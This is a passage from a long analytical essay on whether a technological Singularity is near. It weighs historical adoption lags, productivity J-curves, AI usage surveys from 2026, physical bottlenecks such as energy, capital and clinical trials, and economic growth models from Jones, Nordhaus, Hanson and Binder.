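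Vinge came closer to answering the objection in his replies to two other commentators. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had argued that any group that advanced faster than the rest of humanity would still depend on it for power and supplies. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. In his reply to Sandberg, who had written about how technologies spread, he predicted an era of "instant" or "throw-away" infrastructure. New systems would be so much better and so easy to install "that adoption will be forced", even where owners had invested huge sums in the old ones, though he added that those owners might regard this as a disaster.

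### Why the old ways last

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn called this kind of delay "cultural lag". He argued that a society's material culture, meaning its tools, buildings and machines, usually changes before the laws and customs that people adapt to it. One of his examples was industrial accidents. By the 1870s machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but courts still applied rules that suited small workshops. An injured man had to sue his employer, and he could lose if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Wisconsin passed the first lasting state law for automatic compensation in 1911, after a lag of about forty years, and most other states followed within a decade.

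Some lags last because somebody profits from them. Employers usually won lawsuits over workplace injuries, so they had little reason to want a workers' compensation law until juries and legislatures began to make the old law expensive. Ogburn's term "cultural lag" makes this forty-year delay sound like slowness, but drafting a compensation scheme does not take that long.

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known industrial case in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Economists were then puzzled that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He replied that an observer in 1900 might have said the same about electric dynamos. Power stations had opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares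 took roughly two more decades to reach half.

The layout of the steam factory accounts for much of the delay. According to History News Network, a single huge engine drove a whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors of the building around the engine. Most of the first owners to buy electric motors put them where the steam engine had been and kept the belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange a factory by the flow of materials, according to *AI's three stage revolution*, a blog essay that applies this history to AI. An insurance office that gives its clerks a chatbot and changes nothing else is at roughly the same stage as a factory owner who replaced the engine and kept the belts.

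Redesigning a factory also required new buildings, preferably single-storey, as well as wiring and cheap power from a utility, which could sell cheaply only after many customers had connected. Owners needed architects, electricians and foremen who knew how to plan such a plant, and few people could learn this until some plants existed. Similarly, firms that adopt AI have to put their records in a form the software can use, train staff to check its output, and settle who pays when it makes a mistake.

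Old equipment caused further delay. Suppose a steam mill spends $10 on fuel and labour for each bolt of cloth, while a new electric mill would spend $7, plus $5 a bolt to pay off the building and motors. The steam mill is already paid for, so its owner compares $10 with $12 and keeps it running. A newcomer has to build a mill either way, and a new steam mill would add $4 a bolt to pay off, so the newcomer compares $14 with $12 and chooses electricity. New technology therefore tends to enter through new and growing firms, while old plants survive until they wear out. If factories last forty years and owners replace them only at the end, half will have changed after twenty.

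Vinge would be right when a new system's full cost, including installation, falls below the running cost of the old one, because owners must then adopt it at once. In the same example, the electric mill's full cost would have to fall from $12 to below $10. Software can often meet this condition, since copying it costs almost nothing and people already own the phones and computers it runs on. New systems for hospitals, power grids and courts seldom can, because most of their cost lies in the buildings, retraining and legal changes they require.

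### Why the gains show up late

Productivity growth finally sped up in the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. In David's statistical analysis, the spread of electric motors on factory floors accounted for about half of the acceleration. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson think a new general-purpose technology can even lower measured productivity at first, and they call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

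Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It buys a new system and assigns ten of them to redesign the work around it. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million, so measured output per worker drops by 10%. The ten have produced a better way of working, but national accounts mostly do not count that as output. Two years later all 100 are back on production, and sales reach $11.5 million. Measured productivity jumps, but the statistics omit the investment behind it, so they understate productivity during the redesign and overstate it afterward.

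Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment from the stock market, where firms that invest in computers tend to be worth more than their visible assets. After correcting for hidden investment in hardware and software, they found that American productivity was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than in the official figures. The method assumes that share prices reflect real organisational improvements, which is doubtful in a boom.

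The J-curve is also an easy excuse for a technology that doesn't work, since such a technology produces the same disappointing numbers as one in the dip, and a seller can always say that the upturn is coming. The J-curve explanation becomes testable only when someone says how long the dip should last, or shows that the firms that reorganised earliest are already pulling ahead.

### How long adoption has taken

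Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. They inferred many of the adoption dates using a model in which a country that starts late follows the same curve as an early one, but later. The shape of the later growth in a technology's use therefore indicates when a country adopted it. They concluded that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

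Larger samples give similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) puts the average adoption lag at 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds newer information and energy technologies, for a total of 31, and puts the average at 41 years.

These figures are not forecasts for AI, because the averages include nineteenth-century inventions and countries that were too poor to buy them for generations, and Comin and Hobijn found that countries have taken up newer technologies faster than old ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use for a given technology converge by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence has been three times as fast for technologies developed since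 1925 as for older ones.

A technology's arrival in a country also doesn't mean that many people there use it. A country with a few thousand tractors counts as having adopted the tractor. The 42-year study separates the date a technology enters a country from how intensively people there go on to use it. The World Intellectual Property Organization paper finds that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner, but over the twentieth century they fell further behind in how much they used them.

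The long-run evidence of faster adoption helps Kurzweil, whose chart of the time taken to reach a quarter of Americans covers six technologies.

| Technology | Kurzweil's starting year | Years to reach a quarter of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 35 |
| Radio | 1897 | 31 |
| Television | 1926 | 26 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | 16 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 13 |
| World Wide Web | 1991 | 7 |

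In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the time people take to adopt new paradigms was halving every decade. In his chart, however, adoption time fell from 35 years to 7 between 1876 and 1991, halving about every 50 years. Over the last three entries it halved about every 13 years, but that rate is based on only three points.

Kurzweil's choice of starting years also exaggerates the trend. He counts radio from Marconi's work in the 1890s, when it was used to send telegraph signals without wires. Regular public broadcasting began in 1920, and by 1930 the census found sets in about 40% of American homes. Television, which he counts from 1926, went from about 9% of homes in 1950 to nearly two-thirds in 1955. Once sets and regular broadcasts were available, Americans took up radio and television about as fast as they later took up the Web. The time between an invention and a product that ordinary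 people could use shrank more than the time people took to adopt it.

Generative AI has spread quickly even on the stricter count. By August 2024, 21 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 40% of American adults had used it or a similar tool. But most of them already owned a device they could use it on, and many paid nothing, whereas a radio in the 1920s was expensive.

### AI as normal technology

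The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave More's objection its best-known modern form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They separate four stages between a discovery and its effects. In invention, researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model. In innovation, companies turn it into products. In adoption, individuals and firms decide whether to use the products. In diffusion, organisations, laws and norms change to suit the technology.

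Each stage is slowed by something different. Researchers herd around fashionable ideas. A system that performs well in tests may be too unreliable to sell. Users have to learn what it is good for, and changing an organisation or a law usually requires many people to act together. The stages also affect one another. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argued that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of improvement needed data from real roads, and safety limited how many cars a company could put on the road.

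Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence came from high-stakes decisions. They had studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how individual people will fare, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still ran on statistical methods that were decades old. A newer tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in the company's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

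Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI that improves AI leads to superintelligence within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, although the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital needed meetings, contracts and training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor could ask a chatbot about a treatment plan without any of them. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Among legal professionals, use of AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. People can work with a chatbot much as they would with an assistant, so it entered workplaces without formal approval.

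Alexander and his colleagues also argued that only three adopters matter to their forecast: the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know the technology best. If they use AI to build superintelligence, they can then use it to get past the other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The forecasters also doubted that learning by doing must be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently from experience would not need two decades on the road.

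In September 2025, in a guide to their argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly to the figures for AI adoption. "Deployment is not diffusion", they wrote, because access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people use it or for what. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

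The adoption of thinking models supports both sides. People ignored a more capable system for months when they had to find it in a menu, but use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically. That product change removed a barrier that had looked like human inertia, but no company can remove legal or organisational barriers by updating its software.

The most aggressive adopters pull others along faster in some markets than in others. Where customers can switch freely, a firm that uses AI well takes business from its rivals, which have to copy it or close. In medicine, law and aviation, licences and liability limit how far an aggressive newcomer can expand. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are well known.

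Narayanan and Kapoor make different predictions from their critics, about different things. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not refute a forecast that depends on laboratories, and the leading laboratories already have AI write most of their code. To answer Alexander on his own terms, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that laboratories will also run into limits that better software can't remove. They believe this because they think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves. In a footnote to the guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

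Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously the obstacles to that transformation. They say many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously and think the obstacles won't matter once machines are clever enough. People who take only the obstacles seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously, and they founded a research organisation to study how institutions could adapt.

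Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. Enthusiasts claim that superintelligence will soon cure most diseases. Sceptics reply that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but complain that the discussion usually stops there. They ask whether simulated testing could replace part of a trial and which regulations could change.

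In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues write that adapting to advanced AI will need "dramatic institutional change". This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, which treated slowness mainly as a reason to expect gradual change and argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that AI can run research by itself. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research projects and write papers about them, expert reviewers rejected the results. But if people can shorten lags by redesigning institutions, past lags are a weaker guide to future ones. Governments can also sometimes shorten lags by emergency order.

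### Access, use and effect in late 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, which has made one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments out of date. They had mocked a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because a year later the number had apparently only doubled, and they suggested that the curious had already tried it. Growth since then has come from people well beyond the early enthusiasts.

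Regular use at work is much less common. Gallup reported in November 2026, in "How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work", that 53% of US employees in the third quarter used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. A quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December in "Goldman crunches the layoff math". The Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size.

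The economic effect is harder to see. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026", published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, about the same share as before.

| What the figure measures | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access: people worldwide who use AI | More than 1 billion | |
| Occasional use: US employees who use it at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
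| Frequent use: US employees who use it at work daily | 16% | Gallup |
| Use by organisations: US businesses | 25% | Census Bureau |
| Effect: companies reporting any impact on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey |

The rows do not track one group through successive stages of adoption, because the surveys cover different populations. McKinsey's companies, for example, are generally larger than the typical firm in the Census survey. The rows do show that the technology spread among individuals within about four years and has affected the financial results of a minority of companies. Kurzweil's chart predicts the rapid spread well, and More and David would have expected the limited effect on companies.

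A rough calculation shows why the effect can stay small even when millions of people use a tool every day. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, the best estimate was that generative AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. This assumes that AI makes an assisted hour about 25% more productive. If the 16% of employees who now use AI daily do so for one hour in eight, AI assists 2% of all work hours, and a 25% gain on those hours adds 0.5% to output. An economy ordinarily gains about that much in a few months.

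Hours of use are a poor guide, however, once AI works without supervision. An engineer may spend five minutes giving an agent a task that would have taken a colleague all day. If the same 16% of employees each doubled their output this way, the total would rise by about 16%, or roughly thirty times as much, with no more people using AI. Alexander and his colleagues argued in 2025 that time spent doesn't measure importance, since a government official could settle a tariff policy in a single chatbot session. The share of their work that daily users hand over matters more now, but none of these surveys measures it well.

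McKinsey's flat 37% has several possible explanations. Firms may be in the dip of the J-curve, paying for reorganisation that has yet to bring a return. Competition may force firms to pass savings on to customers, so that a real gain doesn't appear in profits. The effects within each company may also have grown while the share of companies stayed constant. Or the tools may help less than their users think. The J-curve explanation would become doubtful if the share were still flat after another two or three years, since firms that began to reorganise in 2023 should have finished by then.

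The surveys agree that the spread is uneven. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* remarks that in this debate a forecast of "decades", now considered slow, once counted as bold. If software firms changed within three years and hospitals within thirty, many people would see a Singularity in software and little change in hospitals. In 1998, Vinge suggested that the divide between rich and poor countries might give way to one that ran through every country, even city block by city block, and he expected acute social strain.

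### Permission in stages

Institutions can change how fast they take up a technology, as a medical pilot in Utah shows. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a first for the United States. According to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" in *Becker's Hospital Review*, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

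The courts and legislatures Ogburn described took decades to decide whether to keep or replace an old rule. Utah's scheme gathers the evidence for each decision while patients are already being treated. A service's progress also depends on how many patients it treats, so a busy one can earn more freedom within weeks. The state chose to start with lower-risk treatments. Renewals are safer than new prescriptions because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and acne creams seldom do lasting damage.

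The number of patients treated limits what this method can show about safety. If a treatment causes no serious harm in n patients, statisticians can be about 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/n. After 100 patients without serious harm, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 as high as 0.6%. Those limits are tolerable for an acne cream whose worst likely effect is a rash. For a drug that might kill one patient in 10,000, doctors would need about 30,000 cases without a death to rule out that rate with the same confidence, however good the software had become. An online clinic might see that many patients in a few months, but reaching that number for a rare disease could take decades.

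## What energy, capital and physical work would posthuman technology require?

Besides patients, a new technology needs other inputs that nobody can copy like software. Better AI does not make cells divide faster in a dish or concrete set sooner. When a necessary step doesn't speed up, engineers call it a bottleneck, because it limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

A formula usually named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

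overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If p is 0.9 and s is 100, the accelerated part takes 0.009 of the original time and the rest still takes 0.1, so the whole job goes about 9.2 times faster. Even if the accelerated part went a million times faster, the whole job would go less than 10 times faster. Speeding up 99% of the job a hundredfold, instead of 90%, makes the whole job about 50 times faster. Much of the dispute about the physical world is therefore about the size of p, the share of the work that can be accelerated.

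Take an illustrative drug programme that spends four years finding and designing a molecule and eight years on human trials and approval.

| What changes | Design | Trials and approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 1 |
| AI makes design 100 times faster | 15 days | 8 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
| Trials take half as long, design is unchanged | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1.5 |
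| Both | 15 days | 4 years | 4 years | 3 |

The formula covers only how long one programme takes. A company could also run more programmes at once or choose better molecules. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design cut that to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines. Each would still take eight years, so patients would wait most of a decade before the increase reached them.

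Scientists may already be producing hypotheses faster than they can test them. "AI in Science: Early Insights" (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists. On average, the scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking. A longer backlog still has some benefit, since a scientist with fifty hypotheses can test the best five.

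### From a design to a working product

Singularity forecasts combine technologies with very different bottlenecks. Superhuman AI can go from design to product fastest, because engineers can test much of a new model's ability on a computer and copy the model as soon as it works. Its main inputs are chips, electricity and the money to buy both.

*The Age of Em* depends on brain emulation, which starts with a physical scan. Technicians cut preserved tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the cells from one slice to the next. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex made this way. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images filled 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so scanning it the same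 way would produce about 1.7 billion terabytes.

In 2024, the FlyWire project completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Better AI could remove nearly all of that work, but somebody would still have to slice and photograph the tissue. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what a simulation needs, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and forty years later they still cannot simulate everything the worm does.

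Kurzweil expects medical nanorobots to connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s. The nearest existing devices are either small enough or capable enough, but not both. In 2018 researchers folded DNA into tiny tubes that carried a clotting enzyme to tumours in mice and opened when they met a particular protein. These tubes cannot compute or send a message. In December 2025 teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced programmable robots that could swim and sense temperature. The robots measured about 200 by 300 micrometres, while the narrowest blood vessels are less than 10 micrometres wide. They also drew their power from light, which hardly penetrates the body. A working nanorobot would have to be about thirty times narrower, use another source of energy and evade the immune system. Factories would then need to make billions of them, and doctors would need to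 run trials.

More ambitious forecasts rely on a device that nobody has built, the general-purpose assembler that the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986. It would build almost any object molecule by molecule, including copies of itself.

Life extension research is slow mainly because results take so long to observe. The direct way to prove that a treatment lets people live to 150 is to give it to sixty-year-olds and wait ninety years. Researchers hope to use blood tests that estimate biological age instead, but to validate such a test they must check that people whose readings improve live longer. Some drugs extend life in animals. In a 2009 study, rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by roughly a tenth, even though the mice were already old when they started taking it.

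In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses genes normally active in embryos to make old cells behave like younger ones. The company chose diseases of the optic nerve, partly because doctors can reach the eye easily and measure vision. Kurzweil predicts that life expectancy will start rising by more than a year every year in 2029, which leaves less time than a typical drug spends in trials.

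### Chips, electricity and voters

Superhuman AI has the best resource figures of the four technologies, and they show very fast growth that has slowed. "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's November estimate, "Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...", measures how much work by AI agents all the chips sold to date can support. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

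Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had computers that could draw an estimated 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026". That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the largest site's demand doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 970 gigawatts, nearly twice the average output of all US power stations combined. Developers could spread the load over many sites and improve their chips, but the example shows why Kurzweil's projected billionfold gain in machine intelligence depends on much more efficient computing.

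The capital required is also large. Fortune reported in November 2026, in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...", that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Revenue had risen about 47% since the previous quarter, and four more quarters of that growth would bring it to nearly $80 billion a quarter. Anthropic could afford the commitments if the growth lasted, but an early stop would be ruinous, so the amount of construction also depends on how long investors are willing to wait.

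Data centres also need local communities to accept them. On 3 November 2026, US voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly every one, as Political Wire reported in "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects". Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

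Kurzweil compared controversies to stones in a stream, with progress flowing around them. He may be right about the forty-odd local votes on data centres, since the country has more than 3,000 counties and a company that loses in one town can build in another. But his examples concerned research, which scientists can move to places that allow it. A data centre needs land, water and a grid connection, so developers will have fewer places to build if many more towns oppose them.

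### Weak links

Economists have built bottlenecks into models of the whole economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones start with an AI that improves itself, so that its ability A follows dA/dt = A^(1+φ). Growth is exponential if φ is zero. If φ is positive, A becomes infinite in finite time, and if φ is negative, growth slows as the easy discoveries run out. They conclude that even infinite intelligence would directly do rather little for the rest of the economy if production also needs physical tasks. Output explodes only if the superintelligence also keeps raising productivity at those tasks.

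Advances in computing may not always overcome physical limits on other technologies. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly. Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine can turn into work. The best gas-fired plants already convert over 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so no invention could double that figure. In one economic model, long-run growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

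The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much output would rise if only part of the economy were automated. They assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At an elasticity of 1 or more, infinite output of one task would be enough to make total output infinite. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same to a third of the economy, roughly all the thinking work that people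 could do remotely, would raise output by less than a fifth. Even with 95% of the economy infinitely automated, output would rise only 3.6-fold.

These figures assume that the same people do the remaining work as before. The result would be very different if workers freed from other tasks could move into that work, for example if redundant accountants could become electricians. In an economy that runs entirely on labour, automating 95% of tasks would then put twenty times as many people on the other 5%, so total output would rise at least twentyfold.

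Jones and Tonetti also simulate the spread of automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of recent American history, annual growth rises from about 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. For 75 years, the results of that simulation look the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

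The fast scenario can be checked soon, because it begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, and passes 6% by 2030. The historical scenario has a different weakness. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how quickly firms had automated each kind of work, which they call their "heroic measurement". When they halve those rates, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

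### Looking for the acceleration

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of explosive growth in economic statistics. He reasoned that if computers were about to take over production, productivity growth should already be speeding up, for example, and capital's share of income should be rising. In a draft of the study he set the threshold for a Singularity at economic growth of 20% a year. Four of his six tests came out negative or ambiguous. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that they would take a century or more to reach the threshold.

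His data ended before the current wave of AI, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) repeats the exercise with monthly updates. It keeps three of his indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The researchers simulate how each indicator would probably have moved if it had stayed near its 2010 level, and count a reading as strong evidence of transformation if it is higher than 95% of the simulated paths. On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators gave strong evidence, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral.

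The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets. Both were rising before 2020, so they may reflect an older trend as much as AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to jump in any Singularity, was still near its usual level. Electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual, but total energy use was not. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", though the first year or two of a real acceleration might not yet show up in slow-moving statistics.

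### Thorstad's pond and Benford's ceiling

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human-level intelligence. He doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence because fast growth seldom lasts. In 1960, a well-known paper fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and its growth is slowing.

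He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) going from 1971 to 2014, although their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Aghion and colleagues use the same image and note that AI might improve the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond".

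Moore's law also supports the other side, because it held for more than forty years even as research productivity fell, with companies hiring more researchers to compensate. If AI does the research, its own improvements can supply the extra researchers, and growth continues as long as their numbers rise faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad shows that the problems do get harder, which makes an intelligence explosion uncertain but not impossible.

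He also uses the bottleneck formula to show that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can make it run at most ten times faster. But he overstates this when he says in his summary that a single bottleneck is enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, since research that went ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year. His evidence from games is also weaker than it looks. He cites findings that exponential increases in computing power bring only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

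Gregory Benford argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that "a simple resistive term" can tame any singularity, since there are always glitches and failures of power. He gave no equation, but this example illustrates his argument. Under the runaway growth dx/dt = kx², x reaches infinity at a finite time. Adding a resistance proportional to x³ gives dx/dt = kx² − rx³, and x levels off at k/r, where the two terms are equal.

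If resistance rises only in proportion to x, so that dx/dt = kx² − rx, any system that starts above r/k still reaches infinity. To stop it, resistance has to grow faster than x, as congestion, heat or the price of scarce land might.

A ceiling can also be very high. Suppose x starts at 1, k is 0.1 per year and r is 0.001, so resistance is initially a hundredth as strong as growth. Without resistance, x would become infinite after ten years, but with it x reaches 50 after 10.3 years and 99 after 10.8, then levels off at 100. People living through that decade would hardly notice the resistance. Benford's objection rules out a mathematical infinity, which neither Vinge nor Kurzweil had predicted, but leaves open whether the world's wealth levels off at two or a thousand times its present level.

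### What investors would need

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what would make the economy grow as fast as computing power. He argued that a few brilliant inventions would not be enough. If a project promises unusually high profits, rivals race to start it earlier and use up the extra profit. Growth therefore depends on the return from the least profitable project that anyone still thinks worth starting. To raise that return, a technology has to improve almost every kind of capital at once, and bottlenecks make this rare. In his example, nearly free electricity generation would help less than people expect because most of a household's bill pays for delivering the power.

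His model balances the supply of savings against the demand for them. With his assumptions about people's attitude to risk, it gives

A = (d − n) / (i − v)

A is the yearly return on the worst project, counting benefits to everyone, and d is the rate at which people discount the future (3%). n is the population growth rate (1.4% when he wrote), and i is the fraction of a project's benefits that its investor keeps, which he guesses at 50%. v is the share of capital used to make more capital. Consumption per person grows at vA − n.

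| Share of capital used to make more capital | Return needed on the worst project, per year | Growth of consumption per person, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Growth rises sharply as v approaches i, but only if even the world's least attractive project pays back its cost within months. Hanson extrapolated the slow historical rise in v and thought the economy might enter this period of rapid growth in about a century and a half. He accepted that some new technology might bring it sooner, and asked its advocates to explain in ordinary economic terms how it would meet the conditions.

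### Robots that build robots

The best answer to that challenge is a machine that can do any physical job, including building more machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make this case in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-staffed factories could build copies of themselves about once a year. They also think nanotechnology could eventually cut the copying time to weeks or days, but that depends on assemblers nobody has built.

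In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers and reinvested its output. He assumes AI that can do any remote job, and argues that it could also operate robots. Using government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, he calculates that such an economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He argues that the present economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them.

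The investment would easily pass the test in Hanson's model. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot working round the clock replaces labor paid at $30 an hour. It saves $5,040 a week and pays for itself in six weeks, a return of several hundred percent a year. Even if it worked at a third of a person's speed and stood idle half the time, it would pay for itself in about eight months. The weak point is the assumption that robots can do the work. Binder notes that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are simpler tasks than wiring a house.

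Electricity would lag behind the rest of the build-out. Binder estimates that generating capacity would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. He thinks minerals would last, since mining is only about 1% of output, but cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time towards two years.

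He also has an answer to the problem of weak links. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Accountants, for example, would have to become electricians. Retraining them would take years, but in his scenario the twentyfold growth also takes several years.

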